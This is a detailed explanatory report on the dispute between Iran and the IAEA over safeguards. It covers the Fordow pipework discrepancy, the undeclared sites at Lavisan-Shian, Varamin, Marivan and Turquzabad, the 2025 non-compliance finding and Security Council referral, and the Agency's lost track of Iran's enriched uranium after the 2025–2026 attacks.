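Iran gave notice on 15 February 2021 that it would stop applying the modified text of the rule, and it did so eight days later. It argued that the nuclear deal's terms let it stop performing its commitments after the United States left the deal in 2018. In a note of March 2024, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), Iran described the modified text as one of the deal's transparency measures, beyond what its safeguards agreement required.

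This was a better argument than the one about ratification, but it did not rebut the Agency's main point. Iran had accepted the modified text in 2003, twelve years before the deal, and leaving the deal could only return Iran to its earlier obligations. If the 2007 suspension was invalid, those obligations still included the modified text. In June 2024 the Board called the text "a legal obligation for Iran" (IAEA, 2025).

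For several years the dispute was more about plans than buildings. In 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it had no plan to build a new nuclear facility in the near future and was ready to look for a mutually acceptable solution. Iranian officials had publicly mentioned possible future plants, but Iran did not supply the preliminary design information the IAEA wanted about them, promising it "in due time". The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025.

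### The pipes at Fordow in January 2023

Article 45 of the safeguards agreement requires Iran to tell the Agency about any relevant change in a declared plant's design early enough for inspectors to adjust. In February 2010 the Agency reported that Iran had given it too little notice before starting to enrich uranium up to 20%, which may have broken this rule.

Iran enriched no uranium at Fordow while it kept to the 2015 deal. After the United States left the deal, Iran gradually abandoned the limits, and by the end of 2022 it was enriching uranium to 60% there. In June 2022 it also had the Agency remove all the cameras and monitoring equipment installed under the deal. Inspectors kept their right to visit under the safeguards agreement.

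In January 2023, inspectors who arrived at Fordow unannounced found that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades producing uranium enriched to 60%, and that these connections did not match the design information Iran had given the Agency. Connected cascades feed one another, so the connections affect how enriched the product can become and where inspectors need to measure it.

The inspectors also took environmental samples, which contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, far above the declared level and close to the 90% usually called weapon-grade. Iran told the Agency that the enrichment level might have fluctuated unintentionally when it began making 60% uranium at the plant, or when staff changed a feed cylinder.

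Such a fluctuation is technically possible. The less product operators draw from a cascade for a given amount of feed, the more enriched that product becomes, and flows are unsteady when a cascade starts up. A few particles cannot show how much gas reached 83.7% or for how long. But a deliberate trial run could have left similar traces, and Iran had just changed the pipework without telling the Agency. The Agency examined Iran's explanation and by the end of May 2023 had no further questions about the particles.

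The Agency was less forgiving about the pipes. On 4 March 2023 Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had acted "contrary" to its safeguards agreement. Iran then corrected the design information and accepted more frequent and intensive inspections at Fordow. It also let the Agency install devices there and at its pilot enrichment plant to monitor the enrichment level of the HEU as it was produced.

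Iran's uranium accounts could have been accurate throughout this episode, because rearranging pipes does not change the weight of uranium in a plant and a brief rise in enrichment may not show up in the monthly totals. Inspectors found the discrepancy because they could compare the pipework with a declared design. Before September 2009 they had no declaration for Fordow and no right to visit it routinely, so the same arrangement of pipes could have stood there for years without an inspector seeing it.

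## Four undeclared locations, 2004 to June 2025

Iran eventually declared Fordow, but it never declared four other sites, which the Agency could study only through satellite images, its own sampling and information from other governments. The Agency assessed that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan belonged to a weapons-related programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. It also assessed that Turquzabad, a storage yard in Tehran, later held uranium or contaminated equipment left over from that programme. Organisations outside the AEOI ran the sites, but the AEOI negotiated with the Agency about them.

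Demolition or clearance began at all four locations before inspectors first arrived. The dates below come from the IAEA's comprehensive assessment of May 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2025/25).

| Location | First public report or Agency query | Clearance | Inspectors' first visit | Uranium in the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | May 2003 | December 2003 to March 2004, all buildings | 28 June 2004 | No result, because the ground had been levelled |
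| Varamin | August 2019 | January to May 2004, most buildings | 28 September 2020 | Natural |
| Marivan | July 2019 | July to December 2019, most main buildings; December 2020 to January 2021, a bunker | 27 August 2020 | Depleted |
| Turquzabad | September 2018 | July 2018 to February 2019 | 22 February 2019 | Natural, slightly depleted, and enriched to as much as 18% |

### The inquiry that closed in 2015

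In June 2004, the Board learned of an allegation that Iran had torn down the buildings at Lavisan-Shian to hide nuclear work. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) wrote in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the site was cleared too thoroughly for environmental sampling and that Iran refused to let inspectors see the rubble. Iran told the Agency that the site had held no material it needed to declare, and produced papers showing that the municipality had taken the land for an expressway.

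The wider question of weapons work remained unresolved for another decade. The 2015 nuclear deal could not take effect until Iran cooperated with the Agency's inquiry, and the Agency issued its final assessment that December. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, the Agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. It found that some activities continued afterwards, but it found no credible indications of any after 2009. The Board noted the report and declared that this "closes the Board's consideration of this item".

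The Board closed the inquiry because the Agency had finished its assessment, the work appeared to have ended years earlier, and the deal, which brought much wider inspections, could not start until the inquiry was over. Closing it did not mean the Board believed Iran's denials, which the assessment had just contradicted. The resolution took the matter off the Board's agenda but did not change the safeguards agreement, so Iran still had to report any nuclear material left over from the earlier work.

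The Agency learned of new places to look from the files that Israel took from Tehran in early 2018. Iran was applying the Additional Protocol provisionally at the time, and inspectors used the wider access it gave them to visit Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan between February 2019 and September 2020. Iran stopped applying the Protocol five months after the last of these visits.

### Lavisan-Shian

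In 2019 the Agency had indications that someone in Iran had processed a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003, but it did not know where. In July it sent Iran questions and photographs but received no answer. Further analysis led it to Lavisan-Shian. The Agency assessed that ten such discs, about 10 kg in total, had been available there, and that Iran had used metal from at least one of them in weapons-related work.

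Ten kilograms is a thousandth of a significant quantity of natural uranium, too little to use as bomb fuel. The Agency was concerned because Iran had not reported the metal or the work.

The Agency traced the discs to the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories (JHL), the part of the Tehran nuclear centre where chemists had turned imported UF4 into metal between 1995 and 2000. Iran had declared those experiments in 2003 and handed over analyses of the product. The Agency found that these analyses matched others it held on the metal at Lavisan-Shian, and that the chemists had used comparable methods for both. The metal in the Agency's photographs and videos also looked like the metal made at the laboratories.

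Inspectors searched JHL in September 2020 and November 2021 for the disc in the photographs. They did not find it, but could not rule out that staff had melted it down and recast it as metal already in the declared inventory.

### Varamin

The Agency identified Varamin by matching ground photographs with commercial satellite images. Iran did not answer the questions the Agency sent in August 2019, and it refused a visit in January 2020. Grossi went to Tehran in August 2020 and agreed terms for access to Varamin and Marivan. Sixteen years after the demolition at Varamin, inspectors found particles of natural uranium there. The particles were man-made, so they could not be dust from local rock.

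The Agency assessed that Varamin was a pilot plant used between 1999 and 2003 to turn uranium ore into oxide and possibly, on a laboratory scale, into UF4 and UF6. The ore came from a mine near Bandar Abbas in southern Iran. According to the Agency, when Iran closed the plant, its staff sorted the equipment into 13 shipping containers and classed five of them as essential. One of the five held small UF6 cylinders, heavily contaminated and perhaps full. The programme also planned a larger plant, but the Agency had no information on whether it was built.

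To run Natanz in secret, Iran would have needed a hidden source of UF6. A larger plant could have supplied it, but the pilot plant made laboratory quantities at most.

In March 2022 Iran said that the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004. The Agency replied that neither the satellite images from 1999 to 2004 nor its samples supported this. Iran later argued, correctly, that failing to detect sodium sulphate did not prove that nobody had made it there, but making the salt would not explain the uranium.

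### Marivan

Marivan, near Abadeh in southern Iran, consists of an outdoor explosives test area and nearby support buildings. The Agency located it from photographs, partly by the distinctive shape of the mountains, and inspectors later compared the photographs with the site.

Demolition of the support buildings began in July 2019, immediately after the Agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. On 17 July the Agency asked Iran to stop, but the work continued until December. Iran refused access the following month and granted it in August 2020. Inspectors found particles of depleted uranium in the support area but could not enter the control bunker in the test area. Satellite images later showed that the bunker was gone.

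Iran's account of the demolition changed. In 2022 it said a government ministry had sold the support area to a private buyer, who tore down the buildings to recover the metal. In June 2025 it said the place had been abandoned and scavengers had torn down the buildings. It also said that unknown people had looted the bunkers after the inspection, and that Iran had then removed the bunkers.

Iran said the bunkers were shelters for a bomb disposal unit. The Agency did not find this credible, because people destroying old munitions on a large open range can protect themselves by standing far enough away.

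To explain the uranium particles found at Marivan, Iran said in 2021 that a foreign organisation had run a mine there until 1994, but the country concerned told the Agency that nothing in Iran's information linked that work to the particles. In 2023 Iran suggested that the depleted uranium might have come from mining by another country in the 1960s and 1970s, and the Agency accepted this as possible. The Agency still assessed that Iran had carried out weapons-related explosives tests at Marivan in 2003 and had planned others that would involve nuclear material. It does not know whether the later tests took place, so the evidence that Iran used uranium is weaker at Marivan than at the other three locations.

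### Turquzabad

Iran emptied the Turquzabad yard in the summer of 2018, after Israel disclosed that it had seized the files, according to a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2019), a Washington group that favours strong pressure on Iran. Israel named the site publicly that September. The memo criticised the Agency for acting slowly. The Agency says it started monitoring the yard by satellite but could not at first confirm the report, so it did not approach Iran. From early November it saw workers scraping the ground.

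In January 2019 the Agency asked Iran whether the yard had held nuclear material, and Iran said it had not. Inspectors visited on 22 February. They found many particles of man-made natural uranium, of a kind that conversion work could have produced. Later analysis also found particles of low-enriched uranium and of slightly depleted uranium.

The IAEA noted in 2022 that some of these altered particles resembled ones inspectors had found in Iran years earlier on imported centrifuge components. That would point to second-hand contamination, as at Kalaye Electric. But Iran did not offer this explanation, and the IAEA told the Board in 2025 that it had no assessment of where the LEU had come from.

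The AEOI's spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, played down the first results. He told Iranian media that "particles can fly anywhere," that a private company owned the site, and that anything could have happened there (Institute for Science and International Security, 2019). Iran then described the yard as a scrap business that might have received old equipment from declared plants, including the uranium production plant at Bandar Abbas. Inspectors took samples at the declared plants to test this. A key impurity common in the Bandar Abbas uranium was missing from the Turquzabad particles, and the Agency rejected the explanation.

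The containers are the more serious problem, because they may have held more than dust. The Agency concluded that they had contained nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both, and that workers cut up some in the yard while others were taken away intact in 2018 to an unknown place. In 2022 Iran said it could not identify where the containers or their contents were, but in August 2023 it said that workers had dismantled all of them at the yard. In April 2025 it showed the Agency a video of how quickly a container can be cut up, and offered a visit to the smelter that it said had taken the scrap. The Agency was willing to go, but pointed out that the visit could not show what had been inside the containers. Satellite images did not fully support Iran's account.

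### How a gap in the accounts led back to the yard

In March 2022 Iran decided to dissolve the leftovers of the JHL metal experiments at the Isfahan conversion plant. It declared 302.7 kg of natural uranium, in solid waste and pieces of metal. The material had been under Agency seal since 2003, but inspectors had never been able to measure the uranium in the waste accurately, so the accounts rested on Iran's own figure. In 2014 the Agency had rechecked the balance with better instruments, which measured the waste without dissolving it, and found that the missing amount fell within the margin of error.

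Once the waste was dissolved, inspectors could measure it properly and tell where the uranium had come from. The chemists had made almost all the metal from UF4 from a single foreign supplier. This UF4 contained a trace of uranium-236, at a level the supplier had recorded in its export documents and the Agency had confirmed. The solution at Isfahan contained less uranium-236 than expected because it also contained natural uranium from elsewhere. Iran said some material had been left in the vessel from earlier use, which was common at the plant.

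The added uranium contained none of the marker, so the Agency could work out how much had really come from JHL:

uranium from JHL = uranium in the tank × (uranium-236 level in the tank ÷ uranium-236 level in JHL material)

If a tank held 300 kg, for example, and the level was 95% of the expected one, 285 kg would have come from JHL and 15 kg from somewhere else. The actual calculation showed that the JHL waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003.

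The waste was hard to measure, so an honest mistake could explain the wrong figure, but not where the uranium went. If less of the uranium used in the experiments ended up in the waste, more must have ended up somewhere else. The shortfall was well beyond measurement error, so it counted as material unaccounted for. The Agency took it as a sign that Iran had more metal available than the 10 kg the Agency had already linked to Lavisan-Shian.

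In February 2024 Iran corrected the accounts for Isfahan, which removed the discrepancy there but exposed the one at JHL. That May the Agency told Iran about the missing material, and by September it had raised its estimate of the amount. Iran rejected the calculation in October and withdrew its corrections.

The Agency also compared the dissolved material with the dust from Turquzabad. Some natural uranium particles from the yard had the same proportions of uranium-236 and uranium-234 as the JHL uranium. The Agency therefore concluded that material from the metal experiments, or equipment contaminated by it, had been in the yard. It based this link on its own samples and on uranium that Iran had declared, not on the Israeli files.

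### The assessment of May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked the Agency for a full account of undeclared material in Iran, and the Agency sent it to member states on 31 May 2025. The Agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Marivan and other possible locations had been "part of an undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. It also concluded that Iran kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. It could not tell whether the missing material had been used up or mixed into declared stocks, or was still outside safeguards.

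A Reuters article in the Cyprus Mail, *Damning report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025), noted that the Agency had made many of these findings before but now stated them more definitively. The Agency also called Iran's cooperation "less than satisfactory". It said that Iran had repeatedly withdrawn approval for experienced inspectors, and that the Agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed its highly confidential documents. Iran called the accusation about the documents slander.

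Critics faulted the assessment both for going too far and for not going far enough. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker thought the word "structured" was misleading because it suggested that Iran's weapons work had ended in 2003. They believed the work had continued on a smaller scale and was better hidden. They also complained that the Agency had left out most of the roughly 15 other major sites of the Amad Plan.

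Kelsey Davenport, in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, called the evidence of violations clear but the report "not revelatory". She also stressed its finding of no credible indications that a structured undeclared programme was still under way. The report's new contribution was to show that the metal, the sites and the yard were connected.

### Iran's reply

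Iran answered on 3 June in an 18-page note, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/1297. Iran said it had declared all its nuclear material and activities and had never sought nuclear weapons. Its main objections were that the Board had closed the matter in 2015, that the evidence came from Israel, and that saboteurs had probably planted the uranium.

Iran can cite the Board's own words to support its argument about the closure, and much of the 2025 assessment does concern weapons work that the 2015 inquiry had already covered. Davenport found the argument unconvincing because the Agency was doing its ordinary job of accounting for nuclear material, and Iran could help without confessing to a weapons programme. In practice, though, Iran could hardly say what had become of the metal at Lavisan-Shian without saying what it was for. Still, the Board closed its inquiry in 2015 without knowing about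 the yard at Turquzabad, where the material then was by the Agency's account, so its decision to stop discussing old work could not have settled where that material was.

Iran's objection to Israeli sources is stronger for some locations than for others. Israel is Iran's enemy, has never joined the NPT and, according to Iran, was behind sabotage and the assassination of Iranian nuclear scientists. Iran said that photographs and documents from Israel could not support any conclusion, and that the pictures of Marivan were forgeries. Inspectors had compared those pictures with satellite images and the site itself, and found that they matched. The uranium in the Agency's own samples from Varamin and Turquzabad is evidence independent of the Israeli files. There are no samples for Lavisan-Shian, so the case there rests on documents and pictures. It is supported by their match with analyses that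 Iran itself had supplied, which a forger would have had to obtain and copy.

On 28 May 2025 Iranian officials told the Agency in Tehran that a secret network had contaminated Varamin and Turquzabad to discredit Iran. They said the network consisted of Iranians, some with dual nationality, working with citizens of at least three named countries. As evidence, they presented official documents in Persian, material from Western media and printouts of two emails.

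Israel had got the files out of Tehran and could have scattered uranium dust at Turquzabad too, but saboteurs would have needed the right samples of several types of uranium. Some of the uranium in the dust matched the JHL material, most of which had been under Agency seal since 2003, and other types resembled Iran's old centrifuge contamination. Sabotage also doesn't explain why the yard was emptied or what was in the containers.

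Iran also did not offer this explanation until March 2022, three years after inspectors took the Turquzabad samples. Inspectors had noticed an unusual number of security cameras at one warehouse there, so they asked whether any had filmed the intruders. Iran said the cameras went up only after Israel named the site on 27 September 2018. The Agency replied that photographs, including some in Iranian media, showed cameras there before that date. Iran denied that any such photographs existed in its media and said the Agency should have shown them to Iran.

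Iran had a better case on procedure. It said several claims were new to it, including those about the UF6 cylinders at Varamin and the matching particles at Turquzabad, and that it had been given no chance to respond beforehand. The Agency said it had told Iran about the matching particles, but acknowledged that it had done so only recently and that Iran might need more time. *Iran response to IAEA board report* (2025), a blog post by a self-described long-standing member and supporter of the Agency's safeguards department, rejected the accusation that the department was politicised, but found that some of Iran's points "ring true".

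Iran also cited the number of inspections as proof of its good faith. The Agency carried out 682 inspections in 2024 in the 32 countries without an Additional Protocol, and 493 of them were in Iran. It found no sign there that declared material had been diverted. But those inspections covered only declared plants, and Iran had never declared the yard.

### "No longer outstanding" and "resolved"

In its note, Iran stressed that the Agency had already stopped pursuing two of the four locations. In March 2022 Grossi told the Board that Lavisan-Shian was "no longer outstanding at this stage", and in May 2023 he reported the same of the depleted uranium at Marivan. Iran took this to mean both cases had ended, and accused the Agency of bringing them back in 2025 to make the dossier look bigger.

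The Agency uses "outstanding" and "resolved" more narrowly. An issue is outstanding while the Agency is still pressing the government to answer questions about it. It stops being outstanding when the Agency has no further questions or can do nothing more that would be useful. It is resolved only if the Agency has a credible explanation and knows what happened to the material. In 2025 the Agency stated that "no longer outstanding" did not mean "resolved". Its assessment that Iran had hidden nuclear work at both places had not changed, as the IAEA (2024) had already told the Board about Lavisan-Shian.

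The two cases also left the list for different reasons. Iran had supplied a possible source for the particles at Marivan. The Agency stopped pursuing Lavisan-Shian because Iran had provided no information, the site had been levelled and too many years had passed, so further effort was "unlikely to prove fruitful". A government can therefore end up with fewer open issues if it razes a site and ignores the questions than if it leaves the buildings standing.

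### The finding of 12 June 2025

Grossi presented the assessment to the Board on 9 June and repeated in his statement (IAEA, 2025) that inspectors had found man-made uranium at three undeclared locations. Three days later the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, for the first time since 2005.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution, and 19 of the 35 members voted for it, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, as the German broadcaster DW also reported. Support had narrowed since the 2005 finding, when Russia and China abstained.

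The Board's resolution, as published by the IAEA, based the finding of non-compliance on Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" to cooperate fully and in time over undeclared material and activities, not on the old weapons-related work itself. This wording partly avoided the dispute over the 2015 closure, because the failures all came later. The Board also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, but it did not say that a diversion had happened. It asked for credible explanations for the uranium at two locations, Varamin and Turquzabad, and for the whereabouts of the missing material and equipment.

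Before the vote, Davenport warned that a censure could damage the ongoing US-Iran talks. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker urged the Board to send the case to the Security Council. The Board said the matter fell within the Council's competence but postponed deciding the timing and content of a report. Iran's foreign ministry and the AEOI called the resolution political and responded the same day by announcing the new enrichment plant and more advanced centrifuges for Fordow. The Board cited the finding again in a resolution the following year (IAEA 2026).

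## Reporting after the attacks, June 2025 to December 2026

The enrichment plant that Iran announced after the Board's vote was to be at Isfahan. In a letter to the Agency the same day, 12 June 2025, Iran wrote that it "intends to establish" the plant on the site of its Nuclear Reactors Fuel Company, and that inspectors could examine the questionnaire describing the plant's design there, as the IAEA reported that September. The Agency replied at once that inspectors would come on 13 June to read the questionnaire and compare it with the building. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the Agency cancelled the visit.

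Iran had offered to show the questionnaire at the plant instead of sending it to Vienna, so the Agency has never read it. The Agency does not know exactly where the plant is, what state it is in or whether it holds nuclear material. In late 2025 Grossi said nothing was operating at the location, according to an AP story in Newsday, but in February 2026 the Agency wrote that it did not know whether the plant was running. Iran told the Agency that month that military attacks had hit the site. The Agency wanted to confirm this and offered to read the questionnaire at the AEOI's headquarters in Tehran, which would not have required anyone to enter the plant. Iran did not take up the offer.

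The plant is nevertheless on the Agency's list of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran has declared. The June 2025 attacks damaged seven others that held nuclear material, including Fordow and both plants at Natanz. They also hit the unfinished reactor at Arak and left thirteen facilities untouched.

### From the first attack to the end of the Cairo agreement

The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June. The Agency stopped inspections when the attacks began, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. Iran therefore did not cause the first break in inspections.

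On 13 June Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". According to the IAEA, Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded plant. Iran has not since told the IAEA where the material from the bombed plants is.

On 2 July 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The law gave the council the power to approve any inspection, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Confirms Deal for Access to Iranian Facilities*. In August Iran proposed a new arrangement under which the Agency would request each visit to an undamaged plant separately, and Iran would report on the damaged plants within a month of the deal's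 completion. The two sides would negotiate access to the damaged plants only after that.

Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. Iran agreed to report on the damaged plants and their material "at the earliest possible time", and the Agency would keep giving advance notice of visits to undamaged plants. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, Grossi said that Iran would follow its new internal procedures, which would open the way to inspections. The agreement thus left in place the Supreme National Security Council's power to refuse inspections. Araghchi ruled out immediate inspections.

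The Cairo agreement brought some inspectors back. In October and November they made three visits to the Bushehr power plant and seven to facilities in Tehran, but did not enter any bombed plant. Iran also did not send the report on the damaged plants. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about the enriched uranium and the bombed sites (JURIST, *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*, 2025). Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

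Araghchi blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* noted that Iran had already called the agreement void without formally notifying the Agency. Iran also continued to admit inspectors to undamaged facilities. By 27 February 2026 they had visited each one at least once, except a power plant at Darkhovin that was in the early stages of construction and held no nuclear material.

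### The 2026 war and the referral to the Security Council

On 29 January 2026 the Agency warned Iran that the Agency could not conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use without reports and access. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It added that removing the threats would create the conditions for further cooperation. Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make cooperation conditional on the end of perceived threats.

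The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, 26 days after its letter and two days after indirect US-Iranian talks in Geneva that Grossi attended. The Agency stopped its inspections for the second time. Satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy water plant at Arak, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr.

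Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June. On 10 June the Board passed a resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, telling Iran to supply complete information on its nuclear material and plants "without delay", according to the text the IAEA published. A week later Pezeshkian and President Donald Trump signed a memorandum under which the two sides would settle the future of the enriched uranium as part of a final deal, for instance by diluting it on site under the Agency's supervision. Grossi said that inspections would follow, according to The Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. The Agency repeatedly notified Iran of inspections at the Tehran reactor and the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, both undamaged in 2025, but Iran let no inspectors in.

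On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany argued that the Agency's statute had required the Board to report the finding from the start, and that the Board had delayed doing so to give Iran time (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

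The referral is unlikely to bring new measures, because Russia and China hold vetoes. The Council is also divided over whether the matter is still before it. The Board holds that six older resolutions, which order Iran to stop enriching uranium, came back into force on 28 September 2025. According to a United Nations transcript, China told the Council that the Council's consideration of the matter had ended in October 2025. Iran regards the resolutions as void.

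In its next report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA recorded routine work at Bushehr in September and October and no access anywhere else. It also recorded Grossi's suggestion to the Security Council on 27 October that a revised Cairo agreement could help settle the practical problems at the bombed plants.

### What 440.9 kilograms means

Press accounts usually put Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg, the Agency's estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. Agency staff combined what Iran had reported by 12 June with their own inspections since the previous count on 17 May, and used the plants' past output to fill the gaps. They had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the remaining 8 kg, about a week's production at the preceding month's rate.

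The 60% material was a small part of Iran's enriched uranium stock, which totalled 9,874.9 kg, including 9,040.5 kg in the form of UF6. The weights include only the uranium in the gas. The last column is calculated from the upper limit of each category.

| Enrichment of the UF6 | Uranium on 13 June 2025 | Change since 17 May 2025 | Uranium-235 it contained, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | +169.7 kg | 48 kg |
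| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | +515.6 kg | 301 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | −90.4 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | +32.3 kg | 265 kg |

The common statement that Iran had enough for ten weapons comes from dividing the last figure by the significant quantity for high enriched uranium:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Iran would first have to enrich the material further and then build the weapons. According to PBS, Grossi told AP that having the stockpile did not mean Iran had a weapon.

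The Agency gave the same figure, 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025, in its reports of November 2025, February 2026 and June 2026. News stories often drop the date, as when an AP story carried by PBS stated that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of that size. Nobody outside Iran has counted the material since the attacks, which may have destroyed or buried some of it. Iran may also have moved, diluted or further enriched what was left.

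There is some evidence of what survived the attacks. Iran had stored UF6 enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and the Agency believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% material is still at one site, according to Murphy. In April 2026 Grossi said that inspectors had sealed some 440 kg during their last visit, but that the Agency "cannot confirm" it is still there until they return (UN Geneva, 2026). Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, which the Agency raised with Iran on 6 February. The vehicles might have been removing cylinders, or repairing or blocking the entrance. Iran refused the Agency's request to check the inventory.

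### How the Agency lost track

Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants until days before the attacks, including Fordow on 10 June and the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. After that the Agency received no more accounting reports on new production and transfers. Inspectors also could not check whether the seals were still intact, which they would need to do before relying on the earlier record.

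The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. It told Iran on 30 July 2025 that verification was already overdue, and in early September it reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's nuclear material. On 18 November 2026 its Director General said the gap in its knowledge of the uranium at the bombed plants had lasted about 18 months.

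The Agency had lost a different part of the record years earlier and says it cannot restore it. The 2015 deal had allowed it to monitor Iran's production of centrifuges, of their rotors and bellows (the spinning tubes and the flexible joints in them), of heavy water and of ore concentrate. Iran stopped much of this monitoring in February 2021 and had the remaining cameras and equipment removed in June 2022. Iran has to account for its uranium, which inspectors can weigh again, but the basic agreement does not require it to account for centrifuges, so inspectors have no records against which to check the machines it made in those years.

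The Agency does not know how much 60% enriched uranium remains or how many centrifuges Iran has built. These gaps make each other worse, because Iran would need both feed material and centrifuges to make weapon-grade uranium in secret.

### What a new inventory would take

A new inventory would begin with the special report that Article 68 of the safeguards agreement requires after a possible loss of nuclear material. Iran would have to state where its material is and its condition. The Agency has also asked for updated design questionnaires for the damaged plants. Iran and the Agency could then agree on how inspectors would reach each site. Inspectors would then weigh the surviving cylinders, sample their contents and compare the result with the estimate for June 2025.

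The hardest entries to check would be the losses. Suppose Iran showed inspectors 220 kg of the 60% uranium and reported that the bombs had destroyed the rest. The books would balance, as they did when Iran wrote off uranium at Isfahan in 1998 as process loss. Inspectors would need to find crushed cylinders or contaminated rubble to support the claim, because dust samples alone could not show how much gas had escaped. A fairly small false entry would be enough:

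25 kg ÷ 0.60 ≈ 42 kg of uranium at 60%

42 kg ÷ 440.9 kg ≈ 9.5% of the stock

Wrongly recording less than a tenth of the stock as destroyed would therefore be enough to miss a significant quantity. The problem would be much smaller if the Isfahan tunnels still held most of the material under unbroken seals. Either way, the Agency expects to re-establish the inventory from Iran's reports and the Agency's own verification, so the process would start with a declaration from Iran, as it did in 1974.

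### What the missing information does not prove

The Agency wrote in its November 2026 report that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Agency's inability to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. Evidence of diversion could include a count that came up short, a broken seal on an empty container, or declared uranium found at an undeclared place. The Agency has reported none of these since the attacks, but it has also had no chance to look for them.

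The limited satellite evidence does not suggest that Iran has rebuilt its programme. In October 2026 Grossi said there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear plants. This does not show where the uranium is, since cylinders could be moved without repairing a building.

### Iran's case and the Agency's answer

Iran argues that it cannot report normally on plants that its enemies have bombed and threaten to bomb again. At the Board's September meeting, it called the expectation of normal safeguards "irrational", according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). In November, its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). In a letter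 of 3 November, Iran cited Trump's public threats against its nuclear plants. It still affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its obligations once conditions allowed.

The threats are real. Iran warned of them in February 2026, and the second war began within the month. A full report would also list where the surviving uranium is, which an attacker would want to know. Iran raised the issue of confidentiality with the Agency in November, after the US military offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The Agency promised to protect the information it received.

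The Agency replies that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. It accepts that the attacks created "an unprecedented situation" and has offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns, but not to waive the reports or the access. Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), the four Western governments added that, by the Agency's account, no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out. One of the four had bombed the plants, so Iran had little reason to be reassured.

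Iran's argument is strongest for Fordow, Natanz and the Isfahan tunnels, where inspectors would have to enter bombed areas and their findings could help an attacker. It is much weaker for the undamaged laboratories in Tehran, which Iran opened to inspectors after the first war and closed after the second. Iran has also let inspectors work at Bushehr since the second war began, although that site was attacked in March and April 2026. Danger alone therefore does not explain which sites Iran has closed to inspectors.

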